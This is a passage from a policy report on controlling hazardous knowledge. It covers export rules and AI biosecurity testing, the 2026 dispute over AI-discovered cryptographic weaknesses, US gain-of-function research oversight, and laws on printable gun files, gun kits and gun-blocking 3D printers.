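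Bloomfield and colleagues complain that the rules also hinder tests meant to prevent a biological attack. Before releasing a model, AI companies ask experts to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best experts are foreign, so sharing the questions or results with them may require a licence. Obtaining one can take a month or more, but companies aim to finish the tests in weeks, so they may limit the work to Americans, test less thoroughly or risk breaking the law. OpenAI made a similar complaint to the White House in October 2025, calling export controls one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

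The problem is more manageable under the Commerce Department's rules. Much biological technology needs no licence for the Australia Group's 43 members, and a company can get approval for several years at a time. The State Department's rules are stricter, and their exemptions for close allies leave out biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers, with staff screening, records and audits. They would otherwise keep the controls, because a company that could be liable for its model's answers has a good reason to test it.

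### The 2026 dispute over AI and cryptography

In July 2026, AI companies were still publishing their cryptographic discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

Later discoveries did affect systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The new post-quantum standards, which the government wants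 everyone to adopt quickly, are not affected because they rely on different mathematics.

By then, newspapers had reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the discussions to the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) relays reports that Anthropic stopped in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

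Wheatley also cites a Reuters report that the NSA planned to require security clearances for such research and to demand the first look at new code-breaking discoveries. The agency denied trying to slow AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Democracy Now! (2026) notes in *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* that the NSA's legal authority for such restrictions is unclear. Clearances would probably exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers, in some cases from work they had done themselves.

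Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts part of the case for secrecy (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to replace them. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because people come to trust codes that survive attacks, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest agree that codes should be tested this way.

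Her distinction fits the earlier history. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis did little harm because its researchers had already used the discovery to strengthen the standard. If they had stopped looking for attacks, they might have released a weaker cipher. But a pause has one advantage over secrecy, since a spy cannot steal a result nobody has found. This advantage matters more if the companies' security is poor.

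Secrecy may not last long enough this time for organisations to replace vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. Wheatley cites experts who put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. A comparable model would not necessarily find the same weaknesses, but its users now know that there are weaknesses to look for. On 7 December *The New York Times* named elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much internet traffic, as an area of concern.

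The companies can also restrict research by changing what their models will do. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs 2026) describes new limits that Anthropic announced on 8 December. They prohibit customers from using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may also block legitimate work on new codes and related mathematics. Anthropic expects the limits to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on one of its main models, but cryptographers are a tiny share of its customers, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of their research would be blocked.

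Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that such limits could give the NSA the control over university research that it failed to get around 1980. They would also hamper engineers trying to understand the weaknesses and replace the affected systems. He thinks large companies might negotiate exemptions, but small firms and independent researchers would not. Under the voluntary review of the 1980s, an author who disagreed with the NSA could publish anyway. A researcher whose AI model refuses to help would have to work without it or find another model, perhaps a foreign one.

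## Oversight of gain-of-function research

Rules on gain-of-function research apply when a scientist has only proposed an experiment, earlier than export and secrecy rules, which restrict what researchers may do with knowledge they already have. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties, which in a pathogen may include how easily it spreads or how ill it makes people. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that such changes often occur naturally too. Many of these experiments are harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin.

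Oversight of gain-of-function research comes as close as any other regime to regulating research itself. An export official can check a milling machine's specifications, but a reviewer of a gain-of-function experiment has to judge a written plan before anyone knows the result. Checking who the researchers are doesn't help much either, because most are public health scientists trying to prevent the same pandemic the regulator fears. The harm could come from a laboratory accident or from a stranger who misuses the published paper.

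A government can control a research method by licensing laboratories, requiring a safety committee to approve each experiment, restricting publication, or withholding funding. The United States has relied mostly on withholding funding. It first took this approach in the 1970s, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, made its safety guidelines for genetic engineering a condition of its grants.

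### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two teams produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the NIH funded both. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The scientists wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses to watch for.

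In December 2011 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of two flu papers, one from Fouchier and one from Kawaoka, but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The journals could have ignored this advice, since the government had not classified the research. Flu scientists then agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Nobody found a practical way to give the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board reversed its advice and voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within months.

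The Dutch government instead treated Fouchier's manuscript as a controlled export. He applied for a licence under protest and received it. A Dutch court later ruled that he had needed one, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the licence was required.

By the time the American board saw the papers, the viruses existed and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Reviewing the research earlier would have given officials more options. In March 2012 the government began requiring its agencies to review federally funded work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if scientists expected it to produce any of seven worrying effects.

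### From the 2014 pause to the 2025 order

Several accidents in the summer of 2014 made laboratory safety a public issue. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily.

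The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue. Some of the exceptions concerned MERS, a coronavirus that had begun infecting people in the Middle East. Scientists needed a version that would infect mice so that they could test treatments, and making one could count as a gain of function.

The pause also depended on NIH staff recognising which projects it covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that an informal committee discussed whether a 2016 proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny. The committee relied on assumptions instead of checking further, and let the work go ahead. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, but its account is based on the committee's emails. The NIH has said that the viruses in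 the project were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and added a review for research that would make viruses more dangerous, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. Under the new framework, the health department (HHS) reviewed proposals for work likely to produce an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that was highly contagious and highly virulent in people. The framework exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance.

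By early 2023 the health department had reviewed only three projects. It saw only proposals that funding agencies referred to it, and an agency could reasonably decide that a virus not yet known to spread among people fell outside the definition. The small number could mean that very few dangerous projects sought funding, or that agencies failed to refer them. Outsiders had little information to determine which. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) says the department should publicly share more about how it assesses and mitigates risk.

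The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024 that covered two categories of research. The first covered certain experiments on a much longer list of pathogens and toxins. The second covered any pathogen that researchers could reasonably expect to turn into a pandemic threat, and required review at a higher level of government. Under the NIH rules for applying the policy, scientists and a committee at their institution had to assess the risks and benefits, agree on a plan to reduce the risks, and keep checking the project after it began.

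The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. On 7 May, the NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

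In June the NIH went further, ending support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspending the rest until the new policy was in place, according to a University of Maine summary. Scientists had 13 days to report any other work that met the definition, including unfunded collaborations, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

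The NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. The replacement policy took almost fifteen months instead of four, so the temporary suspensions lasted much longer than the order had implied.

### The 2026 policy

The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and released it on 28 July. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of only requiring a review. It covers any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants or supplies such as food and water. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on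 the research's possible consequences.

An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that halts trade in a crop. It must also seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these results:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening people's or animals' immunity to it, or making a vaccine less effective;
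- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making a population more vulnerable to it;
- creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent.

A footnote adds "mirror organisms" to the first class. These microbes, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and some scientists fear that natural defences would not work against them.

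Research that only might meet the definition can still be funded after review. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal could meet the definition. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and benefits. A single national board then examines the full assessment and normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. It must make sure that the project, with any changes to the experiments, stays outside the ban. To catch scientists who wrongly report no concern, the board can audit up to a quarter of those statements each year.

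If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

The penalties are much like those of the 2026 DNA screening policy, including loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording could support lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

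The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the national board and 120 days, until 17 November, to explain the rules to universities, although another passage allows 180. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued the same day as the policy, that suspended projects would remain suspended until its own requirements were ready. Those requirements appear to be late. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal research rules, still showed no NIH guidance on the policy in late November, although it included the agency's 13 November guidance on DNA screening.

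The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the agency's genetic engineering guidelines with safety rules for all laboratory research on biohazards. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the NIH has not yet adopted a final version.

### How to define a dangerous experiment

Officials have tried to define dangerous research by its method, by the pathogen involved and by the result that scientists expect. The phrase "gain of function" comes closest to defining it by method, since it describes adding an ability. The phrase is too broad, because it covers bacteria engineered to make insulin, and it can also miss dangerous work. In 2005 scientists rebuilt the extinct virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, without giving it any new ability. The 2026 policy therefore needs a separate class for extinct agents.

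A list of pathogens is much easier to apply, because researchers know which ones their laboratory has. But officials can list only the threats they have thought of. The 15 agents in the 2012 policy included no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed almost 800 people less than a decade earlier.

Defining research by its expected result deals with both problems. The definition excludes harmless changes and covers newly discovered viruses as well as famous ones. But someone has to predict the result and decide how bad it would be. The suspended tuberculosis projects show how such a definition can include too much. Drug resistance is one of the main problems in treating tuberculosis, so research on the disease can easily come near the policy's third class. Yet the bacterium spreads slowly, antibiotics can treat it, and experts don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak, according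 to Huxiu. Tuberculosis already kills more than a million people a year, so stopping research on it also does harm.

Other suspended projects studied antibodies, the proteins the immune system makes to fight infection, and did not use pathogens directly. The suspensions puzzled the scientists involved.

Reviewers can also fail to predict a real danger. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Reviewers judging the project by its expected result would probably have approved it, since the aim was pest control. The 2026 policy's duty to stop and report is meant for such cases, but it takes effect only once the organism exists.

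The policy also does not specify which parent strain a reviewer should compare a hybrid virus with when judging whether it is "more harmful". In 2022 researchers at Boston University described a hybrid of the original strain of the COVID-19 virus and Omicron. In mice it was deadlier than Omicron but less deadly than the original strain, so the judgment depends on which parent the reviewer chooses. Anyone drafting a rule against recursive self-improvement in AI would have to make a similar choice between method, system and expected result.

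### Supporters and critics of the 2026 policy

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls the policy groundbreaking because it contains the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He has also argued that funding agencies will no longer evaluate their own work. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says that one clear standard now replaces several "complex and subjective" policies.

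Agencies referred few proposals under the 2017 framework, so supporters have a reasonable case for outside review. The new board is less independent than its name, the "independent third-party review body", suggests. Funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and it makes recommendations for the agencies to consider. But its members will be named and must have no conflicts of interest, and it must report on its recommendations every year.

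The benefits of the banned research are also hard to demonstrate. GAO found that experiments on potential pandemic pathogens had improved scientists' understanding of how these pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on what the work had directly led to. If the benefits are mostly general knowledge and the worst case is a pandemic, a ban on a few kinds of experiment may be sensible even when an accident is very unlikely.

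Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long argued for stricter controls but has doubts about this version. He told *Science* that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

The text allows both outcomes. Many ordinary studies of infectious disease could touch on one of the seven results, so the outcome depends largely on whether a reviewer thinks the consequences could be severe. A cautious reviewer could imagine severe consequences for almost any pathogen, while a lenient one could rely on a footnote that tells reviewers to weigh the harm against possible contributions to vaccines and treatments. The scientists who ran the ferret experiments could have cited that footnote, because they expected their work to help the world prepare for a pandemic.

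Experts can disagree enormously about such risks. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated the danger of experiments on highly contagious, virulent flu strains. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker would become infected by the chance that the infection would spread widely, which gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did the work. They then multiplied this by the likely death toll to get an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made the risk far smaller, at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

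Neither side could test its estimate, because the event had not happened. The dispute helps explain the appeal of a ban, which doesn't require agreement on an estimate. But the 2026 policy still requires risk-benefit assessments for every doubtful case, so the same disagreement returns.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. She points out that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The penalties make this uncertainty a bigger problem, because scientists who report a possible concern face months of review and those who wrongly report none risk losing five years of funding, so it may be safest for them to study something else.

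Nobody has yet measured such an effect, and projects that scientists never propose are difficult to count. The evidence so far is the 40 suspensions and several more that the NIH has since added. The NIH made the first 40 under the 2025 order, so the new board could still let many of those studies resume. If most of the tuberculosis studies restart with few changes, the problem will have been delay more than prohibition.

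The American Society for Microbiology argues that shutting down several broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather see investment in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Better facilities reduce the chance of an accident but don't prevent someone from misusing published results.

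### Private money and foreign laboratories

The president can introduce a funding rule quickly, because attaching conditions to grants does not require a new law. The rule also affects the great majority of American universities, which depend on federal money, but it has limited power over everyone else.

| Where the work takes place | What the 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| Any American laboratory, with federal money | Bans dangerous gain-of-function research and requires review of doubtful cases |
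| A university that receives federal life sciences money, on a privately funded project | Requires the university to identify and report the work each year, and encourages it to stop dangerous projects |
| A company with no federal money | Encourages similar oversight and warns that failure may affect later applications for federal money |
| A laboratory in a country of concern, with American money | Bans all life sciences funding |
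| A laboratory in another foreign country, with American money | Applies the same ban on dangerous research and requires adequate safety oversight |
| A foreign laboratory with no American money | Encourages it to stop dangerous research |

The funding ban does not cover private projects. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law. An interagency group is supposed to look at options for private work. The draft NIH safety rules would cover some private projects, because they would apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project. But they regulate safety and would not extend the funding ban to private projects.

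Existing law covers part of the private sector. Regardless of who funds them, laboratories that hold certain especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", must register with the government and have their staff vetted. They also need permission for a few types of experiment. The law does not cover agents that have not been added to the select agent list.

Bills introduced in Congress in early 2025 would have only partly closed the gap, because they would not have restricted companies that never applied for federal grants. According to GAO, one Senate bill would have banned federal research grants to institutions that did certain gain-of-function work. Two others would have created an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research.

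The policy also largely excludes computer-based research. Scientists may design a new biological agent with software unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but the ban can apply once a federally funded scientist proposes to make the agent. The White House also plans a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI, but the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This approach focuses on physical work, which is easier to inspect than a calculation, but it leaves a dangerous design unregulated until someone tries to build it.

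The United States can withdraw its money from research abroad and try to persuade other governments. Withdrawal stops a project only if no one else will pay for it, and a laboratory that finds another sponsor can continue the same experiments without telling American officials anything. The United States also loses some of its influence when it withdraws, since an American board had a say in how Fouchier published his Dutch research largely because the NIH had helped fund it.

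## Printable gun files and unserialized gun kits

Funding rules have little effect on people who pay for their own work. American gun law has a similar problem with people who make guns at home, because it relies on manufacturers and dealers to do the checks.

### One regulated part

Americans can buy most gun parts freely. Federal law concentrates on the part that holds the firing mechanism, called the frame in a handgun and the receiver in a rifle. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Bondi, Attorney General, et al. v. Vanderstok, et al* (2025) quotes the Gun Control Act of 1968, which defines a "firearm" to include any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, or that "may readily be converted" to do so, and also "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". A bare frame is therefore legally a firearm, so the manufacturer must put a serial number on it, and a licensed dealer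 must record the sale and run a background check on the buyer. Police who find the gun at a crime scene can use the number to trace it to the first buyer.

This upstream control is efficient, but it relies on frames being made in factories. Federal law generally lets people who may own a gun make one for themselves without a licence or a serial number. Few people had the skill or tools to do so until digital design files for 3D printers and kits containing an almost finished frame made it much easier. Sellers of the kits argued that the unfinished part was not yet a frame. Guns without serial numbers are commonly called "ghost guns".

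### The order to Defense Distributed

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company led by Cody Wilson, posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether the files were technical data under the arms export rules. Posting them could count as an export because foreigners could download them. The company complied, but people had already downloaded about 100,000 copies. The government could not recall those copies, and published model weights pose the same problem.

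Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its freedom of speech. In 2016, a divided appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions during the case because it gave more weight to national security. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The Trump administration settled in mid-2018, agreeing to let the company publish the files and paying about $40,000 of its legal costs. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement at the end of July. He struck it down in 2019 because the State Department had not properly explained the change in policy.

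The government was also moving most civilian firearms from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. Those rules normally exempt published information, which would have let people post the files without a licence. In 2020 Commerce therefore made an exception that requires a licence to post any file that a printer or computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a frame, receiver or whole gun. Lawsuits delayed the transfer of the files until 2021, when another appeals court held that judges had no power to review the transfer.

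Krause (2026) records in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the company has been publishing its files again since 2020 but now screens visitors to its website and turns away people outside the United States. Export rules can therefore influence a publisher that can be identified and located. But they were poorly suited to the main worry, Americans printing guns in the United States, and states began to pass their own laws on that.

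### State laws and the question of speech

About a third of American states regulate homemade guns. Eleven generally prohibit 3D-printed ones and six more require serial numbers on them, according to figures from the gun-control group Everytown reported in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). A few states also restrict the files used to print guns. California lets officials sue people who knowingly distribute them, with some exceptions.

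In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed. The company took its printable gun files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. That November the state made it a crime to distribute, "by any means", digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer.

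The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. They argued that all computer code is speech, relying partly on the encryption cases of the 1990s. In February 2026 Krause, writing for a unanimous appeals panel, rejected that argument. She held that the First Amendment can protect code only when the particular use of it communicates ideas, so purely functional code is not protected.

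An earlier court had compared source code to a musical score, which also takes training to read. Krause replied that playing music is always expressive, but code can make a machine do something without expressing anything. She found navigation charts a closer comparison. Courts treat an aeronautical chart as a technical product, like a compass, even though it conveys information, but they treat a book about mushrooms as expression. Judges should therefore consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys.

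The challengers lost because their complaint gave too little information for the court to apply this test. It listed many types of file, including some that merely discussed gun laws, without explaining which ones New Jersey had banned or what ideas those files expressed. The challengers had declined the trial court's offer to let them add these details. Their claim that the law violated a right to make guns also failed, because they did not allege that it had stopped anyone from printing one.

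The two sides describe the ruling differently. Everytown Law, the gun-control group's legal arm, presents it as confirming that the Constitution lets states restrict such files. That overstates the ruling, because the panel never decided whether these files are protected. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) attributes the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities". That is more accurate about the files but understates the new test, which requires challengers to show what their code expresses before a court will consider whether the state has gone too far.

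The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Josh C, in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, notes that their petition also revives a long dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas, so even a Supreme Court ruling might not settle the speech question.

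### The 2022 rule on kits

Kits raise a simpler legal problem because companies sell them. The sellers' argument depended on the difference between a finished frame and a nearly finished one. For years the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) accepted that many unfinished frames were not firearms, so companies sold them by mail without serial numbers or background checks. *Garland v. VanDerStok* (Langholz, 2025) states that buyers could assemble some kits into working guns within minutes using common hand tools.

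Under an ATF rule that took effect in August 2022, a kit now counts as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and a partly complete frame counts as a frame if the buyer can readily finish it. The ATF judges "readily" by factors such as the time, skill and equipment the work requires. Sellers of these products need a federal licence and must run background checks, record sales and add serial numbers, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The rule did not ban kits, and people who had already made a gun for their own use did not have to add a serial number.

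Kit companies and gun owners sued, and a Texas judge struck down the rule in 2023. The Supreme Court let the ATF enforce it during the appeal, then upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relied largely on the observation that people often name a manufactured object by its intended purpose before it is finished. A writer may call an incomplete manuscript a novel, and a shopper may call a box of parts a table. Gorsuch applied this reasoning to the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained everything needed for a pistol and took a novice about twenty minutes to assemble. The Gun Control Act also expressly covers starter guns, which need some conversion before they can fire a bullet, so Congress cannot have meant only weapons that are ready to use.

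Gorsuch reasoned similarly about frames. A frame that needs only a few minutes' work with common tools can still be a "frame" in the ordinary sense, and the ATF had treated some unfinished frames that way for decades. At some earlier point in manufacture, the object is just a piece of plastic or metal, but Gorsuch did not say when it becomes a frame. The challengers had attacked the whole rule in advance instead of its application to a particular product, so the government only had to show that the act covered some kits and some unfinished frames. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that the Court gave no opinion on any other specific item. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought that the ATF had rewritten the statute to cover parts that Congress left out.

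A seller can therefore still try to stay outside the rule by leaving more of the work to the buyer, but each extra step puts off some customers. Deterring those customers is probably the most the rule can achieve, since it has no effect on someone who can make a frame from raw material.

The decision left the rule in force, but sellers can still challenge its application to individual products, and the ATF can narrow its definition through a new rule. President Trump had already ordered the attorney general in February 2025 to review the previous administration's gun regulations.

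### What police recoveries show

The main national evidence is the number of privately made guns that police recover and report to the ATF for tracing. Lieb gives the Justice Department's figures for 2017 and 2023, and the department's earlier publications cover the years around the rule.

| Year | Privately made guns recovered and reported |
|---|---|
| 2017 | About 1,600 |
| 2021 | About 19,300 |
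| 2022 | About 25,800 |
| 2023 | Nearly 27,500 |

Recoveries rose about a third in 2022 but only about 7% in 2023, the rule's first full year. In California, recoveries fell 17% in 2025, to 37% below their 2021 level, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

The timing is consistent with the federal rule having worked, but there are other possible explanations. California tightened its own law on unserialized guns in 2022, so we cannot separate the effects of the two measures using the state figures. Gun crime was also falling. Firearm homicides reported by California police dropped 19% in 2025, slightly more than ghost-gun recoveries did, so that year's decline in recoveries may have had little to do with either measure.

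The national count also has problems. Many police departments choose whether to submit a gun for tracing, and they once had little reason to submit one without a serial number, so some of the early rise probably reflects better reporting. Guns also last for years, so one built from a kit sold in 2021 may turn up in 2025, long after sales have stopped. A state that bans possession gives police a new reason to seize ghost guns, which can raise the count just as the law starts to work. Conversely, a kit sold with a serial number drops out of the count even if the buyer makes the same gun. Police can then trace the gun, which was one purpose of the rule, but the lower count does not mean fewer shootings.

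The federal report also does not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers, so it cannot show whether people moved from kits to printing. There are signs that some did. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) cites an Everytown report on recoveries of 3D-printed guns in twenty cities as evidence of a growing threat. However, Everytown campaigns for stricter laws, and twenty cities may not represent the country.

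Most people who want a gun for a crime have other ways to get one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that ordinary commercial guns still account for nearly all gun violence. In 2025, 42% of the guns that California police recovered and traced had come from dealers in other states. Comparing states that passed ghost-gun laws at different times, as economists did with the cold-medicine laws, would show more reliably whether the laws reduce shootings than counting recovered ghost guns does.

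### Printers that refuse to print guns

Because gun files are hard to recall and printing a gun requires no kit, some officials have focused on the printers. In March 2025 Alvin Bragg, Manhattan's district attorney, asked the Chinese manufacturer Creality to install software that would detect gun designs. A New York bill that year would have required background checks for people buying printers capable of making guns. In May 2026 New York instead passed the first American law requiring printers to block the printing of guns.

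Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* describes software that would examine every design before printing and block any that could produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The state may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, for developers to use in training and testing the software. The law's definition of a 3D printer also covers machines that cut material away under computer control, so it includes many of the machine tools that export officials worry about.

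California followed in September, after its legislators had weakened the bill. The June version would have had the state's justice department write the standard, required manufacturers to attest that their printers complied, and banned sales of any other printers from December 2029. It would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that the final law depends on ASTM International, a private standards organisation, to write a standard.

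| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A working group of experts advises; state officials write the rules | ASTM International, followed by state guidance within two years |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the rules come out, so probably 2029 | After ASTM's standard and the state's guidance |
| What could prevent it | The working group finds the technology unfeasible | ASTM publishes no standard by July 2029 |
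| Main exemption | Businesses with both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |

Neither law requires working technology yet. According to *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, an article on the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, ASTM is very unlikely to produce a standard, and without one the California law would have almost no effect. Bauer-Kahan, the law's sponsor, said that it "stops these weapons at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026), but it does not yet stop any.

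Engineers disagree about whether the software can work. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready to use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said "it's not going to work" because criminals will alter designs or print elsewhere. His association supports both states' legislation anyway, and he called it mainly a political statement.

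Copiers can block the copying of many banknotes because central banks print a pattern on the notes for the machines to detect. Gun parts carry no such mark, so software has to identify them by shape, and harmless objects can have similar shapes. Rory Mir of EFF cites pipes and an S-shaped wall hook as examples.

Gun parts are rare among print jobs, so most of the jobs blocked by even a good filter would be harmless. Suppose one job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would stop about one gun part and 1,000 harmless objects. Requiring a closer match before blocking a job would reduce the false alarms but make it easier to get an altered design through.

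EFF is also concerned that if the software sends designs to a remote server for checking, the operator could see people's private or commercial work. It adds that manufacturers could use the requirement to lock customers into their own software and supplies, and that a later government could add other shapes to the forbidden list. New York's working group has no duty to publish its deliberations or protect consumers. The law also makes some sharing of gun files a crime. Legislators reduced that offence from a felony to a misdemeanour and protected people who reasonably believe the recipient will not print a gun illegally, but EFF says it is unclear whether that protection covers possessing a file in order to share it.

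Supporters reply that current laws are too easy to ignore. Samuel Levy of Everytown calls 3D printing "the new frontier of the fight against ghost guns", because it gives children and people with felony convictions a way to get guns they cannot legally buy. Bragg told ABC7 New York that the law could be "a complete game changer" (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). New York's feasibility test addresses part of the technical objection, since the state cannot impose the requirement while its own experts think it unworkable. The privacy objection remains, because software can work well and still record what people make.

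Blocking software might deter a teenager who downloads a file on impulse, but it would do much less to stop someone who makes guns to sell and has every reason to find a printer without it. New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) bans only selling or delivering printers that lack the software. Like the relocation locks on new machine tools, it does not affect machines people already own. Decker estimates that there are more than three million 3D printers in the world, and manufacturers will keep selling printers without the software in New York until at least 2029.

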